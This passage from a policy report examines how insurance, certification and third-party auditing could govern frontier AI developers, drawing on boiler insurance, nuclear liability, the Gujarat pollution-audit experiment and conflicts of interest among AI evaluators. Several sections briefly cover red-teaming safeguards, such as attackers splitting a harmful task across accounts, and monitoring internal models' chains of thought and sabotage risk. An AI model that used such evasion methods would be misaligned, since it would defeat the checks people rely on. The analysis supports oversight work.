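Fire statistics do not show how many fires UL prevented. Electricity was spreading to millions of buildings, so electrical fires could have become more common even as each appliance became safer. A national wiring code, city inspections and better fuses also arrived in the same period.

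### When the premium stops reflecting the danger

An insurer might charge an AI developer less for having an audit if the audit makes a loss less likely. Suppose a developer has a 2% chance each year of causing a $100 million loss, and its policy covers all of it. The insurer would pay out $2 million a year on average, so it has to charge at least that much. If a $0.4 million audit halved the chance of a loss, the average payout would fall to $1 million a year. The insurer could then cut the premium by $1 million, leaving the developer $0.6 million better off after paying the auditor.

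Now suppose the possible harm is $10 billion, with the same 2% chance. The expected harm is $200 million a year. The policy still pays no more than $100 million, and the developer has only $400 million in assets, so the victims can collect at most $500 million. The insurer still expects to pay $2 million a year, so its premium stays the same even though the expected harm is a hundred times greater. The developer's expected loss is $8 million a year, and the other $190 million falls on victims or taxpayers.

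The $0.4 million audit would still be worth buying, but a more expensive safeguard might not be. A safeguard that halved the risk at a cost of $20 million a year would spare the public $100 million in expected harm but save the developer and its insurer only $5 million combined, so neither would have a financial reason to pay for it.

Lawyers call a company "judgment-proof" if it could not pay what a court might order. Trout estimates that commercial insurers will cover no more than about $20 billion for a single company. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could probably pay that much themselves, so Trout expects insurance to do less about this problem at the richest developers. Insurance might still help them by bringing in outsiders who are less optimistic than their founders and less eager to release a product first.

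### What a certificate proves in court

Liability insurers care about what courts will make their customers pay. In an American negligence case, the court usually asks whether the company took reasonable care. A certificate is evidence of this because it shows that the company followed a recognised practice and let an outsider check, but it rarely settles the case. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the appeals court still held the owner responsible, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

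A court would also look at what the auditor examined. A management certificate would not show that releasing a particular model was reasonable. An audit can even weaken the company's defence, because a plaintiff can use the report to show that the company knew about a dangerous fault and ignored it. In research on cyber insurance that Trout cites, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found that insurers helped firms hire lawyers who hid damaging information. Some American bills would make certification far more valuable by protecting certified developers from certain lawsuits.

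Injured people can sue certifiers too, even without a contract with them. Many American courts follow a rule in the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law on civil wrongs. Under this rule, a firm that agrees to do work needed to protect other people must do it with reasonable care. The firm may be liable for physical injury or damage if its carelessness increased the danger, if it took over someone else's duty to the victims, or if people relied on its work.

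In 1890 a New Jersey court held that a boiler insurer could be liable to a neighbour for a careless inspection. In *Hempstead v. General Fire Extinguisher* (1967), a federal court let a claim proceed against UL over the explosion of a fire extinguisher whose design it had approved. Two years later, in *Hanberry v. Hearst*, a California court let a shopper who had slipped in her new shoes sue the publisher of a magazine that had given the shoes its seal of approval.

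To hold a certifier liable, however, the victim has to show that it was careless in work it had agreed to do, and that this contributed to the injury. A firm that audited only a developer's management could reply that it had never agreed to test the model. Courts are also less willing to make certifiers pay strangers for purely financial losses. A small AI evaluator, like the developer in the example, could not pay for a $10 billion disaster.

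### Insurers step back from AI

Many companies have had some insurance for AI without asking for it. An older policy may cover defamation, for example, without specifying whether a person or a chatbot wrote the words. Insurers call this "silent" cover. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), the start-up where Trout works, published a report in July 2026 with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI. The report estimated that silent cover accounts for more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI and that most of this risk is unpriced. According to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026), some people in the industry consider such warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new policies.

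aicentral reports in *The coverage gap* that AIG, WR Berkley and Great American asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from standard corporate policies. Berkley's proposed wording would exclude claims tied to any actual or alleged use of AI. AIG told a regulator that it had no immediate plans to use its exclusion.

The Insurance Services Office, an American organisation that drafts policy wording, wrote three standard AI exclusions for general liability policies, which became available in January 2026. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* explains that the broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI. Each insurer decides whether to add the exclusions.

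By November such exclusions were also spreading through professional liability policies, according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026). Insurers have not settled on a common approach (Rosanes, 2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*). John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

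An insurer that excludes AI accidents from its coverage has no reason to inspect AI systems. But these exclusions may lead businesses to buy separate AI policies, whose sellers need some way to tell careful customers from careless ones.

### AIUC-1

AIUC launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors (Fortune, 2025). Its standard, AIUC-1, covers AI agents, which can take actions such as issuing a refund or changing a file. AIUC told Insurance Journal (2025) that the standard builds on frameworks such as NIST's and adds clear requirements that an auditor can check.

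A company must submit its agent to simulated attacks every quarter and to a yearly review of its legal, technical and operational controls to earn the AIUC-1 certificate, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Fieldguide, Inc*. AIUC-1 is closer to UL's approach than ISO/IEC 42001 is because it includes testing the product. Schellman audits companies against AIUC-1, and BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* offers an audit of operational controls.

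The certifier LRQA, a commercial partner of AIUC, names the software companies UiPath, Intercom and ElevenLabs as early adopters. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, has also announced insurance for its voice agents and claims that certification allowed "leading insurers" to offer AI-specific cover for the first time (Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*). The policy's limits and exclusions determine how much risk those insurers took on. The three adopters build business products, and a certificate for one of their agents is little evidence of how a frontier developer manages the underlying model.

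AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser, who writes on security, reports the criticism that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents caused losses. Hartford combined similar roles, and boilers exploded often enough that careless inspection would show up in its claims. The founders' argument is weaker if other insurers bear most of the losses while AIUC earns fees. It is even weaker for rare disasters, because a lax certifier could collect premiums for years before one happened.

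### Can insurers handle a catastrophe?

Insurers usually set prices from past claims, and AI has produced few. But they have sometimes priced risks without much history. Trout cites a 1981 study of nuclear premiums, which inferred that insurers expected serious reactor-core damage about once in 400 reactor-years. A government-commissioned study had estimated once in 20,000. A 1992 review of actual events found the insurers' figure more accurate, though they may simply have charged extra for uncertainty.

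Insurers did much worse with terrorism, a danger they had barely considered. Before September 2001, American insurers commonly covered it in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks that month cost them $32.5 billion.

Many AI losses may also occur at once. A fire in one factory seldom starts a fire in another city, so an insurer can pay for it with premiums from customers who had no fire. But thousands of businesses may use the same AI model, and one flaw could produce claims from all of them. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon said insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at a single company, but he was much more worried about a failure that hit many customers at once, according to aicentral. Insurers can limit what they pay, but victims then bear the rest, as in the $10 billion example.

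Critics also doubt that insurers will inspect much. Kenneth Abraham and Schwarcz made this case in "The Limits of Regulation by Insurance" (2022), and Trout accepts that there are many failures. Insurers of company directors often do little to prevent misconduct, and employment insurers tend to coach firms on avoiding lawsuits. Raising the premium or disputing a claim can be cheaper than learning how a customer operates. Boilers were unusually well suited to inspection because there were many similar ones and an engineer could see corrosion. Trout expects insurers to make more effort when they cover a few big companies for very large losses, since waiting to learn about the risk from claims would be too expensive.

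### The nuclear precedent

A government can create insurance that the market would not offer alone, as happened with nuclear power. Utilities were reluctant to build reactors without cover, and insurers would not accept unlimited risk. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators to carry insurance, limited their total liability and promised government money above the private cover. Insurers formed a pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers, to share the risk.

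Congress has since replaced most of the government's share with money from the industry. Each reactor site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Beyond that, Congress decides whether to provide more. Each utility therefore has a direct financial interest in how its peers run their plants, on top of the fear of shutdowns that helped INPO. The insurance pool also inspects reactors and adds a surcharge for poor results. Its surcharges correlate with the findings of the NRC and INPO, so the insurers seem able to tell better plants from worse ones.

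Trout proposes a similar duty for leading AI developers, who would have to insure against specified catastrophes, preferably through a company they owned jointly or a pool of insurers. Insurance from a developer's own subsidiary would not count. A jointly owned insurer or a pool could fund safety research and learn from incidents at every member. Trout (2024) says in an earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, that such insurance would not fully replace regulation.

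*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) explains that the Price-Anderson Act caps nuclear operators' liability at the maximum insurance available to the industry, so operators would not pay the full cost of the worst possible accident. A government guarantee for AI would have the same weakness unless the government charged developers for the risk it took on, which it would find as hard to price as insurers do. The Three Mile Island accident led to payments of only about $71 million, and no American accident has yet drawn on the upper layers of insurance in the nuclear scheme.

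An AI pool would also have only a few large members, while the nuclear scheme spreads its costs over more than 90 reactors. A flaw shared by several leading models could cause losses for most of the pool's members at once. The NRC can refuse a licence to an uninsured reactor, but the United States has no general licence for training a frontier model.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that public buyers use their contracts to require frontier developers to hold explicit insurance cover for AI risks, and that governments quickly approve or reject insurers' requests for exclusions. Two of the paper's many authors work for AIUC, which sells that kind of cover.

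## Who pays the auditor, and what that does to the findings

Unlike AIUC, most certifiers don't sell insurance, so they have no claims to pay if they certify a company carelessly. BSI and Schellman earn their fees from the companies they certify, and each developer that signed the White House Accord will hire its own auditor. Under this auditee-pays model, auditors know that a company that dislikes a harsh report can hire a more lenient auditor next time.

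### When a lenient report pays

Suppose an auditor discovers a serious fault at a client. It can report the fault and perhaps lose the client, or pass the client and hope that nobody finds out. For an auditor that cares only about money, leniency pays if

q·f·T > p·L

Here q is the chance that an honest unfavorable report loses the client, f is the yearly fee, and T is the number of years of business at stake. The chance that someone catches a false pass is p, and L is what the auditor would then lose from lawsuits, fines and the departure of other clients. The left side is the expected cost of honesty, and the right side is the expected cost of leniency.

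In an invented example, a client pays its auditor $1 million a year, has five years of business left to give, and has a 50% chance of leaving if the auditor reports a failure. Reporting the failure honestly then costs the auditor an expected $2.5 million. If a false pass has a 5% chance of being discovered, and discovery would cost the auditor $20 million, the expected cost of leniency is only $1 million. Two reforms would reverse this result. One is neutral assignment, in which someone other than the client picks the auditor, so a bad report hardly affects the auditor's future work. The other is re-inspection, in which a second examiner repeats some of the audits, so a false pass is more likely to be discovered.

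| Arrangement | Cost of honesty (q·f·T) | Cost of leniency (p·L) | Which pays? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client chooses the auditor (q = 0.5, p = 0.05) | $2.5 million | $1 million | Leniency |
| Neutral assignment (q = 0.01, p = 0.05) | $0.05 million | $1 million | Honesty |
| Re-inspection (q = 0.5, p = 0.2) | $2.5 million | $4 million | Honesty |

Re-inspection only has to raise p above 12.5% in this example. Forcing clients to change auditors often would also help because it reduces T, though each new auditor would have to learn the business from the start. As long as the client chooses the auditor, a higher fee makes matters worse because the auditor has more to lose by upsetting the client.

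The auditor's size also matters, because a small evaluator worth $2 million cannot lose $20 million. Even with re-inspection, leniency would cost it an expected $0.4 million, far less than the $2.5 million that honesty would cost. Neutral assignment would still make honesty the cheaper choice, but only slightly.

Auditors care about more than money, and many would report the fault even if they lost income by doing so. But the inequality also leaves out an incentive for leniency, because an auditor who has already decided on a pass can skip much of the work. A lenient auditor may still be honest. Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore argued in 2002 that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when deeply involved in a client's interests.

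### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on changing these incentives comes from factories in Gujarat, India. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons to measure pollutants in the air and water. The auditor then sent a report to the plant and the state pollution regulator.

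The court had tried to keep the auditors honest by barring a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row and letting the regulator strike off an auditor for a false report. These rules limited T and raised L, but they achieved little because p was close to zero. The regulator considered the reports so unreliable that it only skimmed them. Plants said they paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors were presumably skipping measurements to work at the lower price.

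Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) redesigned this market with the regulator's help in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions, around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned 233 plants to a new system for two years and left the other 240 under the old rules.

Under the new system, the researchers picked each plant's auditor at random. A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Engineering colleges that did not compete for these audits made unannounced visits and repeated a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor took them. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely the auditors' readings matched the colleges' results. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500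 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some of the plants under the old rules. Auditors there had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For airborne particles, they reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, but the colleges found only 19% in that range and 59% above the limit. An auditor who invents a reading has good reason to choose one just below the limit, because it passes without looking suspiciously low.

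The new system cut false passes by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some continued, since auditors still reported more plants just below the particle limit than the colleges did. Several audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants in the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from better auditors.

The plants also cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old rules, mainly by polluting water less. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, so the share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose. Part of the estimate depends on a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules, and capping the extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Plants had reason to fear an honest report because the regulator could cut off their water and electricity, and had disconnected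 about a tenth of them in the year before the study. An honest report would threaten an AI developer much less under the White House Accord, because the developer has no duty to show it to a regulator.

Duflo and colleagues tested random assignment, central payment and re-inspection only together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Accuracy pay started a year later, and the pollution that auditors reported jumped at that point. This suggests that accuracy pay had its own effect, but the evidence is the timing, not a random comparison. The researchers also argue that the parts depend on one another. With central payment alone, plants could still shop for a lenient auditor, and a randomly assigned auditor who was paid too little could still skip the measurements.

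The money in the pool was raised for the study, so it is unclear who would pay for a permanent scheme. Pollution is also unusually easy to re-inspect, because a second laboratory can measure the same chemical at the same outlet a few days later.

### Factory auditors and credit ratings

Both the makeup of an audit team and who pays for the audit can affect the findings. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at almost 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries, all by one large auditing firm. Audit teams reported more violations when none of their members had audited the factory before, when they had more experience and training, and when they included at least one woman. They also reported more when the buyer, rather than the supplier, paid for the audit.

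Short and colleagues suggest that returning auditors tend to look where they looked last time and come to see things as the managers do. The study counts reported violations, without a second measurement like the one in Gujarat, so a longer list may not always be more accurate. Suppliers that pay for their own audits may also differ from other suppliers. Even so, the result for returning auditors suggests that changing who pays would leave some of the bias in place.

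Credit-rating agencies had strong financial ties to their clients and long relationships with them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that packaged mortgages into bonds needed good ratings to sell them, because many investors could hold only highly rated bonds. The bank paid for the rating and could choose who gave it. It could describe a planned bond to several agencies, learn what rating each was likely to give, and hire the most generous. A fairly small group of banks arranged most of these bonds, so an agency that upset one bank could lose years of fees.

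Congress's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities to which Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. The collapse in house prices surprised many honest forecasters too, so the downgrades alone do not prove that banks had bought their ratings. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that provide better evidence. John Griffin and Dragon Tang found that, at one agency, the staff who monitored complex bonds judged them more accurately than the business-oriented team that rated them. Günter Strobl and Han Xia compared an agency paid by bond issuers with one paid by investors, and found that their ratings of the same companies differed most where the issuer-paid agency seemed to have the most business at stake, as the left side of the inequality would predict.

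The penalty for a bad rating could be large, but it came late. In 2015 the parent company of Standard & Poor's paid almost $1.4 billion to settle government claims over its ratings, many years after it had collected the fees. In 2010 Senator Al Franken had proposed that a neutral board choose which agency rated a new bond, and the Senate voted for it. The final law called for a study first, and the Securities and Exchange Commission never adopted the system.

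### "Soft pressure" on AI evaluators

Some AI evaluators charge developers nothing but still depend on them. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a leading non-profit evaluator, takes no payment from AI companies or their employees apart from free use of the companies' models, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). METR has disclosed that this free use and its work on unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. An evaluator of frontier models has little to evaluate without access to them, so f in the inequality can stand for the value of that access as well as a cash fee.

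Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so the companies will keep working with them, CalMatters reported. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California Assembly member who has worked on laws about AI auditors, said in an article republished by Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators tell her they "have to be careful" if they hope to be invited again. Neither Saurous nor Bauer-Kahan identified a finding that an evaluator had softened. Readers of the published reports could not easily find one either, because a softened report looks much like an honest report on a safer model.

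The evaluators' weak bargaining position is easier to document. NPR reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, five business days to examine GPT-6 Astra before its release, but gave it only four. According to a voluntary standard that several evaluators follow, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its tests. A financial auditor given so little time might refuse to sign the accounts, but if an AI evaluator refuses, the developer may go ahead without it.

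Developers have also sought influence over what evaluators publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks as saying that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October 2026, although both had publicly promised evaluators editorial independence the month before. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserves the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports. OpenAI said it removes confidential information and does not seek approval over the full text. On its page *Strengthening safety with external testing*, OpenAI says that assessors publish detailed work after a review for confidentiality and accuracy.

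Developers have genuine secrets to protect, and an evaluator can get facts wrong. But the same detail may be both a trade secret and the best evidence of a danger. If the developer decides what to remove from the findings, it can lower p, the chance that a false pass is caught.

Insiders can also expose a false pass. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whichever account is right, other employees may now hesitate to tell an evaluator about a problem.

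In November OpenAI announced METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as outside assessors. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI negotiated different terms with each. In many cases OpenAI can approve the members of the assessment team and choose which employees they interview. Mother Jones is not neutral, since its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but some of these limits appear in the announcements.

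### The evaluators' letter

The evaluators tried to agree on terms before most of these contracts existed. On 18 September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, published an open letter titled *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*. An embedded evaluator works inside a developer for a long period instead of testing a finished model from outside.

The letter's signatories, who numbered more than 200 by October, want evaluators to keep full editorial control and to disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. They say an AI company should not own or govern the evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on its findings. Each developer should admit several evaluators with different expertise and let them say where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff. The evaluators should be open about their methods, findings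 and terms of access. Their access should match that of the company's own safety staff, according to Jefferson Public Radio's account of the letter.

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, Faculty, would struggle to meet the condition on other business. Faculty is an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, which also helps Anthropic sell its products to companies. NPR found that the two companies' press releases did not mention this possible conflict. Short and colleagues cite earlier research in which private inspectors were more lenient when they had a chance to sell the client other services. Those sales add to the business at stake in the inequality, perhaps far more than the evaluation fee does.

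Editorial control and a ban on payment for results would rule out the crudest abuses but leave most of the left side of the inequality unchanged. The condition on independence still allows a developer to pay the full fee for a critical report, let the evaluator publish every word, and choose someone else next year. Admitting several evaluators at once would help more, because the others might contradict a lenient one, which raises p. That works only if the evaluators look for the same problems, but developers have so far tended to hire them for different specialities.

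The forum also has a longer standard, AEF-1, which sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that AEF-1's conflict-of-interest rules overlook recent industry jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and cannot deal with an evaluator's hope of future access. Omitting job offers is serious, because an offer from a developer could easily be worth more to an individual than any fee. But Bak-Coleman goes too far in describing the evaluations as clearly captured, because a loophole in the rules doesn't show what evaluators have done.

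### A clearinghouse for AI audits

Ten days after the letter, Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh published a plan that resembles the Gujarat experiment. In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), they propose a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, fund them through industry fees and assign them to companies. California's advisers have similarly suggested that state officials consider assigning the auditors.

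Assignment would bring q close to zero, because a developer could not replace an auditor that had criticised it. Accreditation would raise L even for a small non-profit, which would lose all its assigned work if the clearinghouse withdrew its accreditation. But an accreditor that only checks qualifications and procedures would catch few false passes. To raise p, the clearinghouse would have to pay a second team to repeat some evaluations, as the engineering colleges did.

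An AI evaluation is harder to repeat than a water sample, because the company may have changed the model and two skilled, careful teams may find different faults. If a second evaluation exposed only half of all false passes, re-inspecting one audit in five would catch a tenth of them. The expected penalty in the earlier example would then be $2 million, less than the $2.5 million that honesty would cost the auditor, so re-inspection without neutral assignment would no longer be enough to deter false passes.

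The clearinghouse's main weakness is its voluntary fee scheme. A developer that cannot change its auditor could still threaten to leave. If five or six developers provided most of the money, the clearinghouse would have a reason to keep each of them content, so the conflict of interest would move from the auditor to the body that appoints it. A compulsory fee would solve this but would need a law that Congress has not passed.

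Assigning auditors also requires several competent ones to choose from. In the first year of the Gujarat experiment, 42 audit firms certified for the same kind of plant were working in the market. Andrew Freedman, who runs the non-profit Fathom, told NPR that the world has a few dozen AI evaluation organisations. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that the specialised non-profits and government institutes probably had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI. They put METR at about 21 to 50 people and Apollo Research at 15 to 20.

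SecureBio assesses biological risks, Apollo concentrates on deception by models and Transluce is known for examining models' internal workings, so the clearinghouse might have only two or three qualified candidates for a given test. Excluding anyone with ties to the developer could reduce that number further. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with enough expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies during their careers. METR, for instance, shares a research centre with some AI company staff. Strict rules on past employment could therefore leave the clearinghouse with independent auditors who do not understand the systems.

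Some of the developers' conditions would worsen the shortage of evaluators. According to Reuters, one measure under discussion would stop an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets but tie up scarce staff and make each evaluator more dependent on a single client. Anthropic's right to approve reports from new firms gives those firms less independence than established evaluators have, at a time when the field needs more firms.

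Scarcity can also give evaluators more bargaining power. If the law required an audit and only three firms could do it, a developer would find it hard to dismiss one for being strict, so q would fall even without a clearinghouse. Today a developer can instead skip the audit or hire a less specialised firm. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that changing the balance of power requires a legal duty to have outside evaluations, with rules on how thorough they must be.

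### Pooled, philanthropic and public money

Siegel Singh has also suggested that companies and governments pay evaluators from a common fund, an idea that Anthropic has endorsed, according to Jefferson Public Radio. This is easier to set up than a clearinghouse, but its effect depends heavily on who chooses the evaluator. If the fund pays whichever evaluator the developer picks, the inequality is unchanged, because the evaluator in the example still has a 50% chance of losing $5 million in work after a bad report.

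A fund could do better by giving each evaluator a fixed grant for several years, whether or not any developer invited it back. An evaluator that lost a client would then lose access but no money. Long grants would also ease the shortage, because a new organisation could hire and train staff before it had clients. Neither benefit depends on a large fund. Brundage and colleagues note that even a small levy on the industry might pay for a substantial expansion. They also list insurers and business customers as possible payers, but they recommend no single model because there is so little evidence beyond the Gujarat study.

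Philanthropy already funds many evaluators, which removes the cash fee from the inequality but creates other dependencies. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), the first part of Bak-Coleman's critique, traces links between the AI Evaluator Forum's members, the AI industry and donors associated with effective altruism. An evaluator may hesitate to damage a company in which its donor holds shares, or to publish a reassuring result if its donor believes that AI threatens human survival. In the second case the inequality still applies, but f is the grant and the evaluator is tempted to exaggerate the danger.

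A mix of donors with different views would reduce both pressures, and full disclosure would let readers judge whatever pressure remains. But donations don't solve the problem of access, as METR's position shows. They can also stop when a donor loses interest, so they are a poor way to fund audits that a law requires every year.

A publicly funded institute does not need developers' fees to survive. According to Brundage and colleagues, Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, which makes it larger than the best-known non-profit evaluators. It still needs developers to give it access, and ministers who want investment from AI companies may not welcome a harsh report. A government that took over all evaluations would also have to recruit from the same few hundred specialists as private evaluators, and could leave those evaluators with too few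 staff.

A public institute might make better use of its staff by re-inspecting a sample of private audits. It would be large enough to repeat a few evaluations a year and, like the engineering colleges in Gujarat, would not compete for the original contracts. Private evaluators would then have to assume that a well-resourced team might check their work. The government would have to guarantee the institute access to the same model and records, since a developer could otherwise keep a lenient audit from being discovered by refusing the second inspection.

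## What an auditor of an AI developer can check

The engineering colleges in Gujarat could check an auditor's work because they measured the same pollutant at the same outlet. Product certifiers similarly need a property that someone can measure, a test that another laboratory can repeat, and a product that stays the same after the test. An electric kettle meets all three conditions, while an AI model meets each only in part.

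### A kettle and an AI model

No unit exists for measuring the help a model might give to someone planning an attack. A laboratory that tests a kettle, by contrast, measures how much current leaks to its metal parts and compares the reading with a limit in the standard. That reading is clearly connected to the danger because doctors know roughly how much current harms a person. An evaluator of a model can count how many virology questions it answers correctly, but the score doesn't show how much closer a user would come to making a weapon. Brundage and colleagues report that evaluators make different assumptions about who might cause harm and how, and often don't state the criteria for a pass.

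Another laboratory can repeat the kettle test with its own meter and should get nearly the same reading. An AI model can answer the same question differently each time, so evaluators have to run each test many times. The result also depends on how they word the task, what tools they give the model and how long they let it work. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots. A second evaluator has far more to reproduce when the model is an agent that works for hours with a browser and a code editor. Evaluators also keep some of their questions secret so that developers can't train models on them, which makes the test harder for others to repeat.

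UL's inspectors visit factories to confirm that the kettles being sold have the same design as the one tested in the laboratory. An AI developer, by contrast, can change how its product behaves overnight without altering the underlying model, for example by rewriting the standing instructions, loosening a filter, adding a tool or sending some users' questions to a different model. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift, and describe an early project, stampr-AI, that looks for changes in a model's "fingerprint" through the ordinary interface. An auditor could use such a tool to detect that something had changed, but someone would still have to decide whether the change was large enough to require a new test.

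### What there is to examine

When testing one product isn't enough, an auditor also has to examine the company. The easiest parts to check are its documents and procedures, using evidence such as safety policies, risk assessments and records of who did what. A pass means that the procedures exist and that staff appear to follow them, which is roughly what an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests.

An auditor can learn more by comparing a company's public claims with its private records. METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage, using unredacted internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. METR (2026) later reviewed another Anthropic risk report, which relied heavily on unpublished evidence such as internal tests and a staff survey. METR stated that it had not judged whether Anthropic was right to leave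 that evidence out. Readers therefore know what the review did not cover, which most certificates do not disclose.

Auditors have to test a model directly to check how it behaves. Evaluators want to test both the version that customers will use and a "helpful-only" version without the usual safeguards, which shows what could happen if those safeguards failed. A model that completes a dangerous task definitely has the capability, but a pass means only that these evaluators did not find it with the methods they used, and more skilled evaluators might have. A pass also covers only the model tested, and a developer usually has many others, including early versions, special editions for particular customers and internal tools.

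To assess safeguards, an auditor has to attack them. If each attempt to get past a safeguard has a probability r of succeeding, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − r)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this equal to 5% gives r of about 3/n, so after 3,000 failed attempts the auditor can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 0.1%. If users made ten million similar attempts a year, that rate would still allow 10,000 successes. Real attackers also look for methods the auditor didn't try, such as dividing a harmful task into innocent-looking parts and spreading them over several accounts. Brundage and colleagues point out that to test for this, evaluators need to be treated like ordinary customers, and they need legal protection because they will have to break the company's terms of use.

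Auditors have the most mature methods for checking information security. Companies already hire penetration testers, who try to break in with permission, and many hold certificates for ordinary data protection. Passing a penetration test means that testers with a certain level of skill failed to get in by the routes they tried, though a foreign intelligence service might still succeed. The auditor also has to check how the company stores its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because these may be less secure than its public service. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without any of the company's safeguards. Brundage and colleagues consider outside scrutiny of these AI-specific dangers far less developed than conventional security audits.

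Developers also use models internally, often before release and with broader permissions than customers get. An auditor needs a list of those models, details of what they can access and logs of what they have done. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the risks from such models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Even a good result can't rule out a model that the company failed to mention. To check for one, the auditor would need to account for how the company used its computing power and look for undisclosed training runs.

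A developer's decision-making is the hardest thing to judge from outside. The evidence includes release checklists, minutes, records of staff objections and private interviews. Passing an audit could show that the company followed its own rules when it released a particular model, but those rules might be too lax. Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside assessment of a frontier developer's safety culture. One might show, for instance, whether managers push safety staff to approve a model in time for its launch.

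### Four levels of assurance

Two audits of the same company can differ greatly in depth. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how deeply an auditor looked and what it had to take on trust. The costs below are their rough estimates, and the forecasts date from January 2026.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor takes on trust | Cost | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
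| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; questions put to several versions of a model, with some internal information | Most of what the company says about itself | $300,000–$600,000 | Already achieved in a few cases |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; a partial view of the model's workings, internal records and staff interviews | That the samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
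| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models and training data, with authority to examine any area | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, with large investments |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several teams | Very little beyond well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, with large investments |

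An AAL-1 audit can find obvious faults, such as a dangerous capability that shows up in standard tests. It cannot detect deliberate concealment or reveal much about the rest of the company. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the company's own tests and checks that the model on sale is the one it examined. This should expose carelessness and selective reporting, though a company determined to cheat could still hide a separate system. An AAL-3 audit should catch most concealment, but someone other than the company would have to pay for it.

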